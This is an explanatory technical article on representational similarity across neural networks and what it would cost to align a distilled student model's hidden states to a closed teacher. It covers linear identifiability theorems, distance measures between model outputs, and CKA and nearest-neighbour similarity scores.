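# Representational similarity across models and the cost of aligning a student to a closed teacher

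## Hidden states, teachers and students: the question and its three costs

A neural network processes an input in stages and represents it at each stage as a list of numbers. Two networks trained from different random weights produce different numbers for the same input, but the arrangement of inputs relative to one another is often similar. Two sentences that lie close together in one network tend to lie close together in the other. Researchers call this representational similarity.

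Representational similarity might be useful in knowledge distillation, where engineers train a small model (the student) to imitate a larger, more capable one (the teacher). If the two already arrange their inputs in similar ways, matching the student to the teacher's hidden states might cost little, even for a closed teacher, whose owner publishes neither its weights nor its architecture. Whether it does depends a good deal on which cost is meant.

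### What a hidden state is

A transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, works on tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A component called the tokenizer cuts the text into them. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to whatever came in. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, write the rule as

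H^(k+1) = H^k + f^(k+1)(H^k),

where H^k is a table with one column for each token position and f^(k+1) is the computation in layer k+1. After the last layer a final matrix turns each column into logits, one score for every item in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A hidden state is one column of one of these tables, that is, the vector for one token position after one layer. The number of entries in the column is the model's dimension. The teacher that Guigon and colleagues use, a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, has 34 layers and a dimension of 2,560, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 34,000 hidden states, or 87 million numbers. Their smaller student has 18 layers and a dimension of 640. In models of this kind the state at a given position depends only on the text up to that position, never on what follows. (Engineers call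 the running sum that the layers add to the "residual stream". The name has no connection with the residual of a fitted map, which comes up below.)

### Training on outputs and on hidden states

A language model without a teacher learns by predicting the next token of real text, and its loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Distillation adds a second loss, which measures how far the student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary lie from the teacher's. Hidden-state training adds a third, which measures how far the student's internal vectors lie from the teacher's. The total is a weighted sum:

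L = β·L_data + α·L_logits + γ·L_hidden.

The third term can't be computed directly, because a vector of 640 numbers cannot be subtracted from one of 2,560. The usual remedy is a projector, a small trainable layer, often just a matrix, that converts the student's state to the teacher's dimension. It trains together with the student and is discarded afterwards. Guigon and colleagues match the middle layer of each model and measure the squared difference between the teacher's state and the projected student state after dividing each by its length. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, match several layers and use one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with extra weight on important tokens. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, match each student layer to one of an evenly spaced selection of the teacher's layers, with a single projector for all of them.

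Researchers try to match the teacher's hidden states because its outputs give only the end of its computation. Swift and Psounis describe the intermediate states as checkpoints along the way. The hope is that a student with a target at each checkpoint gets more guidance per token of text than one with a target only at the end.

### Why separately trained networks disagree about coordinates

Suppose a layer multiplies the incoming state h by a matrix W. Now replace every h by Rh, where R is any invertible matrix, and replace W by WR⁻¹. The product WR⁻¹Rh equals Wh, so the layer computes exactly what it did before, from entirely different numbers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, make this point about transformers as a whole. Every component reads from the running sum and writes to it through a matrix, so one could change the coordinates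 everywhere, compensate in the weights, and get an identical function. (The normalization steps between layers narrow the freedom in practice, mostly to rotations and reflections.)

The training data therefore do not determine which coordinates a network will use. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, attribute the choice to the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the training settings. They trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it, several times on handwritten digits. They used only two numbers in the middle so that the results could be plotted directly, and the plots look like one picture rotated to different angles. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed that image classifiers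 of one architecture, trained independently on the same data, differ mainly by an orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or reflection.

A two-dimensional example shows how to recover such a difference. Model A gives three inputs the hidden states (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Model B gives the same inputs the hidden states (0,2), (−2,0) and (−2,2). The two lists have no states in common, but each of B's states is A's state for the same input, rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise and doubled in length.

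Someone who does not know this can find the map, a 2×2 matrix, from two of the inputs. Since (1,0) must go to (0,2), the first column is (0,2), and since (0,1) must go to (−2,0), the second column is (−2,0). The map therefore sends (x, y) to (−2y, 2x). The third input was not used in the fit, so it can test the map, which sends (1,1) to (−2,2), exactly what B computed. Two models' hidden states for the same input, such as (1,0) and (0,2), are called paired states.

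The test matters because a map can always fit two independent pairs perfectly, whatever the models. If B's state for the third input had been (−2,3), the map fitted to the first two pairs would have missed it by (0,1). This error is the residual, the part of the target model's states that the fitted map fails to reproduce.

Fitting a purely linear map out of a space of dimension d takes d independent pairs of states. If B also added a constant to every state, the map would be affine (a matrix plus a shift) and would need one more pair. A student of dimension 640 would then need 641 pairs before the first check is possible, and many more in practice, because real states never fit exactly and the fit has to average over the errors. Prior knowledge reduces the number. If we already knew that B was a rotated and rescaled copy of A, with no reflection, a single pair would be enough in the toy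 example. Moschella and colleagues use the same regularity differently. Rotation, reflection and rescaling leave the angles between states unchanged, so comparing states by angle needs no map. A shift does change the angles, and their method relies on the networks' own normalization to remove it.

The choice of coordinates is not entirely free, for two reasons. In a purely linear network the next layer can undo any rotation, but *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a trained image classifier in which retraining the later layers could not undo a random rotation of the earlier ones. Real transformers also favour some coordinates. Elhage and colleagues discuss single entries of the hidden state up to 20 times larger than any other, and provisionally attribute these to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately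 for each stored number. Neither problem prevents anyone from fitting a map, but the large entries affect how to judge one. An entry 20 times larger counts 400 times as much in a squared error, so a map can score well by getting a handful of such entries right.

### What remains unknown without the architecture

Proprietary language models generally return text, so Swift and Psounis treat black-box distillation, which uses only inputs and outputs, as the only option for such teachers. Aligning a student to a closed teacher's hidden states assumes more access, namely that the hidden states are visible even though the teacher's design is not.

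In that situation, much of the design does not matter. The calculation in the toy example used only six vectors, so it would have gone the same way if A had been a transformer and B some other kind of network, or if B had had ten times as many layers. The length of the vectors gives the dimension. Using other internal signals requires more. Matching attention patterns, the tables that record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, requires student and teacher to have the same number of attention heads (the parallel units that compute these tables). Swift and Psounis leave the heads out because heads in separately trained models specialize in different tasks and nobody has supplied a list of which corresponds to which. Stitching, which feeds one network's hidden states through a small trained layer into the later layers of another, requires the weights of those later layers.

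Three facts about the teacher still matter.

The tokenizers determine which hidden states can be paired. *OPRD* (2026) defines its distillation problem for two transformers with a shared vocabulary and compares their states layer by layer and position by position while both process the same token sequence. If the vocabularies differ, position 7 may be the middle of a word in one model and the end of it in the other. Suppose the student splits "unbelievable" into three tokens and the teacher into two. The models are certain to have processed the same text only at the end of the word, so only those two states form a clean pair, and the others have to be dropped or averaged. The method of Pham and colleagues is used within distillation schemes that share a tokenizer, so it does not address this problem.

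The layer matters because states near the bottom and top of a network represent the same token differently. Guigon and colleagues can choose the middle of the teacher because they know it has 34 layers. An outsider with vectors from an unspecified depth has to fit a map from each of the student's layers and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out inputs. For a student with 18 layers, that means 18 fits.

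Normalization is the least obvious of the three. Guigon and colleagues observed that states in Gemma 3 models grow much larger from layer to layer. The mean squared magnitude is about 300,000 in the middle of their teacher, against 100,000 in the middle of an already trained Gemma 3 270M, so they divide every state by its length before comparing. An outsider may not know whether the states have already been normalized. Suppose B now doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so that A's (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) become (2,0), (0,1) and (2,1), which is a linear relation. If B's states are divided by their lengths before the outsider receives them, they arrive as (1,0), (0,1) and roughly (0.89, 0.45). The first two match A's states, which suggests that the models are identical, but the third contradicts this. Someone who knows about the division can apply it to the map's output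 as well and recover the stretch, up to an overall scale.

### Three costs

The word "cheap" can refer to three separate bills.

The pairing cost covers getting access to the teacher's hidden states, running both models on the same text, and recording and storing the resulting vectors. For outputs, engineers commonly store only the 128 highest logits out of a vocabulary of about 256,000. Hidden states can't be cut down this way, as Guigon and colleagues note, which is one reason they record only one layer. At two bytes per number, one layer of their teacher takes about five terabytes per billion tokens.

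The fitting cost is the computation needed to find the map once the pairs exist. This is a least-squares problem, which means finding the matrix that gives the smallest total squared error, and computers do this quickly. Training a projector along with the student also adds little computation. Swift and Psounis train one with 5.2 million weights for a student with 1.4 billion, and Guigon and colleagues estimate that the projector adds about 2.7 per cent to the computation per token for their smaller student.

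The training cost is what it takes to change the student until the residual shrinks. A map can only rearrange what the student's vectors already contain. Suppose the first toy example had a fourth input. The student, A, gives it the same state as the first input, (1,0), while the teacher, B, gives the first input (0,2) and the fourth (0,−2). No map, linear or otherwise, can send (1,0) to both (0,2) and (0,−2). Only changing the student's weights can give these inputs different states, as they have in the teacher.

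Guigon and colleagues count about two operations per parameter per token to run a model and six to train one, which allows a rough comparison. Their larger student has 735 million parameters and their teacher has 3.4 billion. Running both on a million tokens takes about 8 × 10^15 operations, and fitting a matrix to the resulting million pairs takes about 10^13. Training the student on 168 billion tokens, the most that they used, takes about 7 × 10^20, and one pass of the teacher over that much text takes about another 10^21. Producing the pairs therefore takes relatively little compute if they serve only to fit a map, and far more if they serve as training targets throughout. Guigon and colleagues leave the teacher's share out of their totals because they had computed its outputs beforehand, but someone who rents a closed teacher by the token has to include it.

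### The argument and its rival

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models improve, their representations converge toward one shared model of reality, across architectures and even across kinds of data. The argument for low-cost alignment is that, if this is right, a decent student already has the teacher's representation in other coordinates. The pairing cost would then be small, because a few pairs would be enough to find the change of coordinates, or perhaps none would be needed because it could be inferred from the shapes of the two spaces. The fitting cost would be small because the fit is a small linear problem, and the training cost would be small because a little further training would remove the slight residual. The teacher's architecture would not matter, because convergence does not depend on it.

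On the rival argument, representations do converge, but this makes only the fitting cost small. Similar geometry doesn't change access to the teacher's states, which depends on the teacher's owner, or the number of tokens the student must train on, which depends on how much it has to learn. Huh and colleagues also link convergence to scale and competence, so their hypothesis gives the least reason to expect it between a strong teacher and a weak student, which is the pairing distillation is designed for.

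The projector can also keep the student from learning. In the first toy example, with the three original inputs, if A is the student and B the teacher, a projector that sends (x, y) to (−2y, 2x) brings the hidden-state loss to zero. The student then receives no correction from that loss, so when the engineers discard the projector, they have the student they started with. Swift and Psounis hypothesize that a milder form of this happens in real models, where the projector may absorb alignment meant for the student, which is then lost when the projector is discarded. If this holds, the similarity that makes the projector easy to fit also defeats the purpose of the training, and the student can gain only from the residual.

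A small residual may still take a lot of training to learn, depending on what it contains, because the distinctions that make the teacher better at its job may account for very little of the variation in its states. The opposing view is that a small residual leaves little work to do. One way to test the two views is to fit a map from a weak student to a strong teacher and then train the student on the residual. A short run should transfer most of the teacher's advantage if the opposing view is right, whereas the first view implies that this would take nearly as much training as ordinary distillation from outputs.

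## Theory: when two models must have linearly related representations

The argument for low-cost alignment assumes that a student and a separately built teacher have the same representation in different coordinates. This has been proved for one layer of a large family of models, provided the two models give identical outputs. Much of the later theory covers models whose outputs differ slightly.

### The last layer

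Let x be an input, such as the text so far, and let y be one of the possible outputs, such as the next token. The family contains every model whose probabilities have the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The network computes f(x), a vector of M numbers, from the input. Each output has its own vector g(y), also of M numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. In a language model f(x) is the last hidden state (after the final normalization step), g(y) is the part of the final matrix that belongs to token y, and f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit. Researchers call f(x) the embedding and g(y) the unembedding.

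Under this definition, the network may compute f(x) in any way, so f can be a transformer or an older recurrent network. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) include GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers in the family. They also prove the theorem that the rest of this theory builds on, adapting earlier work on recovering hidden causes from mixed signals.

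### Equal outputs force a linear relation

Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same outputs to choose from and the same dimension M, and that they give every output the same probability on every input. Choose one output y₀ as a pivot and take the logarithm of each probability relative to the pivot's. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

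The same holds for the second model with f′ and g′. Since the left-hand sides are equal, so are the right-hand sides. Now do this for M different outputs and write the M difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a square matrix L, and those of the second model as the columns of L′. The M equations become one:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L is invertible, we can move it to the other side and get

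f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so a single linear map takes every last-layer state of the second model to the corresponding state of the first. If L′ is also invertible, then so is A, and its inverse maps the first model's states back to the second's.

The theorem requires M outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, so that L and L′ are invertible. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 outputs, and language models have far more. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and states with 768 entries.

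In the toy example of the previous section, the second model's states were the first's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. Now suppose both models predict one of three tokens, and the first model's unembeddings are (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0). Its state (1,1) then gives the logits 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the second model's unembeddings are the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees and halved, which makes them (0,½), (−½,0) and (0,0). Its state (−2,2) then also gives the logits 1, 1 and 0. The unembeddings compensate for the change of coordinates, as the next layer's weights did in the previous section. The theorem is the converse, that if the outputs agree, the models can differ only by such a change of coordinates.

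For a closed teacher this is good news about architecture. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, point out that the two networks may have any number of layers and need not be of the same type. The proof also shows that the M log-ratios are just Lᵀ f(x), the last hidden state in other coordinates. Someone with the teacher's complete output probabilities therefore has its last hidden state up to a linear map already, whether or not the owner releases it. (How much real services give away is the matter of a later section.)

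The bad news is the premise. A student whose outputs equalled the teacher's on every input would have nothing left to learn from it.

Roeder and colleagues therefore used the mean canonical correlation to measure how close trained models come to a linear relation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model's space such that the two sets of states, projected onto those directions, correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, and so on. The average of the correlations is 1 if the two sets of states are exact linear transformations of each other.

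In a simulation built to meet every condition of the theorem, with 18 classes and two-dimensional states, the score between two randomly initialized networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the score rose with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the last layers much more alike than three earlier layers. This result agrees with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain it, because the four models have different dimensions and different outputs.

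### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover middle layers. One can apply an invertible nonlinear transformation to the middle states of any network and have the next layer begin by undoing it. The outputs and the last hidden state do not change, yet no linear map relates the old middle states to the new ones. Real architectures and real training may not produce such a pair, but equal outputs cannot rule it out. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, call the extension to intermediate layers an open problem. Guigon and colleagues match middle layers, so the theorem does not support their method.

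Different vocabularies are a problem because the proof compares the probabilities of the same output in both models. If the student has 50,000 tokens and the teacher 256,000, most of the teacher's outputs have no counterpart in the student.

A difference in dimension can make the theorem's premise impossible to satisfy. The teacher's log-ratios form a table with one row per input and one column per output. Each entry is a dot product of two M-dimensional vectors, so the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most M. It is exactly M if the diversity condition holds and the states span the whole space. A student of dimension 640 produces a table of rank at most 640, so no amount of training will let it reproduce a table of rank 2,560. The premise therefore cannot hold for the student and teacher sizes that Guigon and colleagues used. Nielsen and colleagues point to later work that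 drops the diversity condition and obtains a weaker kind of linear relation, which might allow comparisons across dimensions.

The remaining gap matters most for distillation, because training makes a student's outputs close to the teacher's but never equal. One might expect nearly equal outputs to give nearly linearly related states.

### Nearly equal outputs can hide unrelated states

Whether they do depends on what "nearly" means. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which distillation commonly minimizes. For one input it is

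KL = Σ p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ),

summed over the outputs and then averaged over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence as small as one likes while no linear map relates their embeddings.

The construction gives all unembeddings the same length ρ and places each embedding nearest to the unembedding of its correct label. A second model assigns the same unembedding vectors to the labels in a different order, and its embeddings change to match. An example with four labels in two dimensions shows why this works.

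| Label | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| dog | (0,1) | (−1,0) |
| car | (−1,0) | (0,1) |
| ship | (0,−1) | (0,−1) |

Each label's unembedding is ρ times its direction, and the embedding of an image is the direction of its label. The second model swaps the directions for dogs and cars.

For a picture of a cat, model 1 computes the logits ρ for cat, 0 for dog, −ρ for car and 0 for ship. Model 2 computes ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0 for the same labels. The models differ only in which wrong label gets the lowest logit. At ρ = 10, both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005, compared with 0.13 at ρ = 3. By symmetry, pictures with the other three labels give the same values.

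The embeddings have not changed. In model 1, the car vector is the exact negative of the cat vector. Any linear map preserves this relation, but in model 2 the two vectors are at right angles. The best linear map sends dogs and cars to one point and cats and ships to another, and its squared error is half the total squared length of model 2's states. Adding a constant shift does not reduce this error.

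Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind. As ρ went from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. A corollary covers ordinary training. If every input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have embeddings that are not related by any linear map.

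This is because KL weights each disagreement by the probability of the output. Only the probabilities of wrong answers reflect how close the cat is to the dog or the car, and when those probabilities are tiny, they barely affect KL. Nielsen and colleagues note that language models often produce such tiny probabilities, since only a few next tokens are plausible.

This proof shows only that such pairs exist. Their evidence that training finds them comes from CIFAR-10, where they repeatedly trained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

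That example shows that equally good models can arrange their states differently, but it is limited. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. Also, ten classes in a plane have to be arranged around a circle, where each class has only two neighbours and classes can easily swap places. A space of 2,560 dimensions doesn't force such an arrangement. I expect the reshuffling to be milder in large models, though the theorem doesn't imply this.

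### Distances that do control the hidden states

A measure that relates outputs to hidden states must be sensitive to small probabilities, so the log-likelihood variance distance, which Nielsen and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares log-probabilities. In each model, it divides each output's log-probability by the typical spread of that output's log-ratio across inputs. It then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies from input to input. If the difference is constant across inputs for every output, the embeddings are linearly related up to a shift. The distance combines the largest of these variations with a corresponding term for the unembeddings and two lightly weighted terms that compare the spreads themselves.

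If this distance is at most ε, then a dissimilarity score between the two models' representations is at most 2Mε. This guarantee is weak. The score ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings and about 0.0002 for 2,560 dimensions. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, which is too far for the bound to apply usefully.

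The measured trend was better than the bound guarantees. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations, and varied less from run to run.

Their 2026 paper uses a simpler measure, the logit distance, which is the root of the average squared difference between the two models' logits after centring each model's logits on zero. A small logit distance guarantees a mean canonical correlation near 1. The guarantee weakens if the teacher's logits vary very little along some direction of its space, because a small error can then destroy the correlation along that direction. In the four-label example, the squared logit distance is 2ρ², so it grows from 18 to 200 while the KL divergence shrinks from 0.13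 to 0.0005.

Nielsen and colleagues also worked out when a small KL divergence is enough. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/256,000, so the KL divergence would have to be around a few millionths for the bound to be informative. Real models give most tokens a probability far below 1/256,000, so in practice the divergence would have to be even smaller. The dependence on τ provably cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

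Matching a teacher's outputs in the usual way therefore does not guarantee matching its hidden states, even at the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues compared the usual training objective with logit distance on synthetic data and image collections. Students trained on logit distance had hidden states closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's, and linear classifiers could recover more of the teacher's concepts from them. The models were classifiers with modest label sets, so it is unclear how far the advantage carries over to language models.

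Logit distance is also hard to use in practice because it requires every logit. Stored teacher outputs are usually truncated, so they lack the improbable tokens whose logits determine the geometry.

The counterexample also weakens the case for hidden-state matching. Models 1 and 2 are equally good at telling cats from ships, so a student does not need the teacher's arrangement to give the teacher's answers on such inputs. Matching the arrangement helps only if something later depends on it, such as performance on unfamiliar inputs.

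### Does training pick the same representation?

Outputs leave the middle layers free, but a training procedure still has to settle on one network out of the many that would give those outputs. If it always settled on the same representation, the middle layers would match anyway. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that this happens for one type of network, the embedded deep linear network:

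output = M_O W_D ⋯ W_2 W_1 M_I x.

Training changes the matrices W, while the outer matrices M_O and M_I stay frozen and represent the rest of a larger model. The network has no nonlinear steps, so it is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix. Two such networks may differ in width, depth, starting weights and frozen matrices. Each may also receive the data through its own invertible transformation, which represents seeing the same things as images or as text. According to the theorem, after training, every layer of one network has the same hidden states as every layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

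In a linear network each layer is a linear function of the input, so a linear relation between layers follows almost automatically. It is more surprising that the relation is a rotation, because the compensated change of coordinates from the previous section, here a matrix T after one layer and T⁻¹ before the next, generally stretches the states in between. Almost all networks with the lowest loss are stretched this way.

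Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, takes finite steps on random samples of the data. To a first approximation, this amounts to minimizing the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient. Changing T doesn't affect the loss, but it does affect the extra term, so the algorithm distinguishes between networks that differ only in T. Ziyin and Chuang show that the extra term has a single minimum along each family of stretched networks. They solve for that minimum and find that the hidden states there don't depend on the frozen matrices or the data transformation, which is why different networks arrive at the same hidden states.

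The result no longer holds when the states depend on how the data were transformed. This happens with weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), when the networks' data contain different features, or when the targets rather than the inputs are transformed. The proof also assumes that prediction errors are independent of the input.

Language model training is nonlinear, and it also meets few of these requirements. Ziyin and Chuang put the similarity of real models at around 0.2 on a scale where their theorem gives 1. The theorem's mechanism also differs from those that Huh and colleagues conjectured (greater capacity, a bias toward simple solutions, training on many tasks), so the proof does not confirm their explanation. At most, it makes convergence less mysterious in principle. The owner of a closed teacher does not publish the training details needed to check whether the theorem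 applies.

### Does the data supply the common structure?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, look for the source of agreement in the inputs, since these are the one thing that two models share. In their account every input has a short list of attributes out of a long catalogue, and a model's hidden state is a weighted sum of one vector per attribute, plus an error:

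f(x) = D (z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + η(x).

The vector z(x) has a 1 for each attribute that is present and a 0 elsewhere, and it is the same for every model. The weights m, the table of attribute vectors D and the error η belong to the particular model. (The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.)

If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two hidden states is roughly a weighted count of the attributes the two inputs share, plus noise and interference between attribute vectors. When both are small, inputs that share many attributes lie close together in every model. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this, in which shared attributes almost determine an input's near neighbours, but the overall geometry may differ between models because they weight the attributes differently.

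Their experiments are consistent with the account. They used an auxiliary network to extract sparse features from many models, and these features typically agreed better between models than the raw states did. Subtracting each model's average state and rescaling to unit length also raised agreement. Among common English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on frequent words, and the shortfall in agreement shrank roughly as one over the square root of the frequency, as ordinary sampling error would.

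Attributes and states are linearly related here within each model, but that alone does not imply a linear map between models. If the catalogue has more attributes than the state has dimensions, a matrix mapping one model's attribute vectors to another's must satisfy more equations than it has entries, so in general no matrix fits exactly, even without noise.

The word-frequency result matters for the training cost. If it extends to a student and its teacher, a fitted map should have its largest residual on rare material, where the student has had too little training data to form a clear representation. A strong teacher is likely to be most useful on that material, and a better map would not supply the clear representation the student lacks.

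### What a small residual is worth

Suppose a linear map from student to teacher does exist and leaves a small residual. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, bound the damage that the residual can do in stitching, when the student's states pass through the map into the teacher's later layers. They express the residual through kernel alignment, which compares the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs in one model with the same table in the other. (The next section sets this score beside its rivals.)

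Let R be the teacher's own error on the task, r the average squared residual, and κ the largest factor by which the teacher's later layers can magnify a difference between two states. For squared-error tasks, the bound simplifies to

√(stitched error) ≤ √R + κ√r.

With R = 0.04 and r = 0.01, the stitched error is at most 0.09 when κ = 1 but could reach 1.44 when κ = 10.

Whether a small residual matters is disputed, and the answer depends on κ. Little ability is lost if the later layers magnify the residual only a little, but if they magnify it a lot, a map can reproduce nearly all of the teacher's states and still lose what makes the teacher good. The second case is possible in deep networks because the residual can grow through many layers, though a bound gives only the worst case. The average residual can't show which case holds, so finding out requires running the stitched model and measuring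 its errors.

Insulla and colleagues note that good alignment implies good stitching, but the reverse need not hold, because the later layers may be insensitive to the directions in which the states differ. They also note that if the only later layer is linear, the stitched error equals the error the first model could reach with its own best linear output layer. Stitching a student in just before the teacher's final matrix therefore measures how good the student's states are for the task, but not whether they resemble the teacher's.

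## Similarity scores: how alike independently trained models are

The theorems cover linear networks and models with equal or nearly equal outputs. A real student and teacher fit neither case, so researchers have to measure how similar their hidden states are. Most recent measurements test the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, many by comparing models across modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text). The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and larger models recover more of the objects behind them.

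### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures toward a common representation. First, each task a model has to solve rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, and predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a very large number of tasks. Second, if a best representation exists, a large network can come close to it, while two small ones may get stuck at different approximations. The third pressure is a bias toward simple solutions, which they conjecture grows stronger with network size and leaves large networks fewer ways to differ. None of the three depends on the type of network.

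They also give a derivation for an idealized world, in which a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from randomly chosen pairs. With enough data, the dot product of its states for two observations a and b becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ) + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If every image had exactly one caption and every caption one image, captions would occur together exactly as often as their images do. A vision model and a language model trained this way would have the same table of dot products between inputs, apart from the constant, which disappears once one subtracts each model's average state. Two sets of states with equal tables differ only by a rotation or reflection, so in that world an orthogonal map would fit with no residual at all.

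Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation strictly holds only when both kinds of observation carry the same information. Real data don't always meet this condition. In their example, an image can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Two scores and their chance levels

Take n inputs and two models, A and B. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs according to A's states, and let N_B(i) be the same for B. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

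m = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The score equals 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both models. It doesn't depend on how far away those neighbours are or on their order.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, near or far. Let K be the table of dot products between A's states after subtracting their average, and let L be the same table for B. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ),

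where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. If one reads each table as a single long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Rotating a model's states or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

In the four-label example from the previous section, model 1 put cat, dog, car and ship at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and model 2 swapped dog and car. With k = 2, the cat's neighbours are dog and ship in model 1 and car and ship in model 2, so one of the two agrees. The other labels give the same result, so the neighbour score is 0.5. For CKA, each model's table of dot products has 1 for a label with itself, −1 for two labels at opposite points and 0 elsewhere. The opposite pairs are cat–car and dog–ship in model 1, but cat–dog and car–ship in model 2, so only the diagonal entries are nonzero in both tables. The sum of products is therefore 4,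 the sum of squares is 8 in each table, and CKA is 4/√(8 × 8) = 0.5.

The two models agree less than a random pairing would on average. Matching their points at random would give an average of 2/3 for each score.

For the neighbour score, the chance level is k/(n−1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. For CKA it depends on the models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give it as

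√(r_A · r_B) / (n − 1),

where r is the effective dimension of a model's states. This is close to 1 when nearly all the variation lies along one direction, and grows as the variation spreads over more of them. In the example both effective dimensions are 2, which gives 2/3. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 200, two unrelated models would score 0.20 on average, and with 500 they would score 0.49. Larger models usually have longer state vectors, so their CKA can rise with size even if they share nothing.

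### The measurements of 2024

For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models. They averaged each caption's hidden states over its tokens, clipped unusually large entries and scaled the result to unit length. Then they computed the neighbour score with k = 10 for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

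The highest score Huh and colleagues report in this comparison is 0.16, where chance is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. They leave open whether this means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. Their first attempts used CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

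"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs. Models that could solve more of 19 image-classification tasks represented the photographs more similarly, while weak models differed in many ways. However, competence is hard to separate from other factors in this collection. Seventeen of the models are transformers, and 49 are small convolutional networks (an older design that scans an image with local filters), each trained on a different set of images, some of them synthetic. Some of the weak models may therefore differ because they learned from different pictures.

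*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also cautions that models may be converging partly because researchers share preferences and hardware and want to imitate human reasoning. That would damage the paper's philosophical claim but hardly matters for distillation, because a teacher that resembles the student is equally easy to map whether the resemblance comes from laboratories copying each other's recipes or from both models having learned the structure of the world.

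### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines how much of the reported trend comes from chance levels that rise with model size. The formula for CKA shows that chance levels rise with width. They also rise with depth, because researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 noisy scores will exceed their average even if the models have nothing in common.

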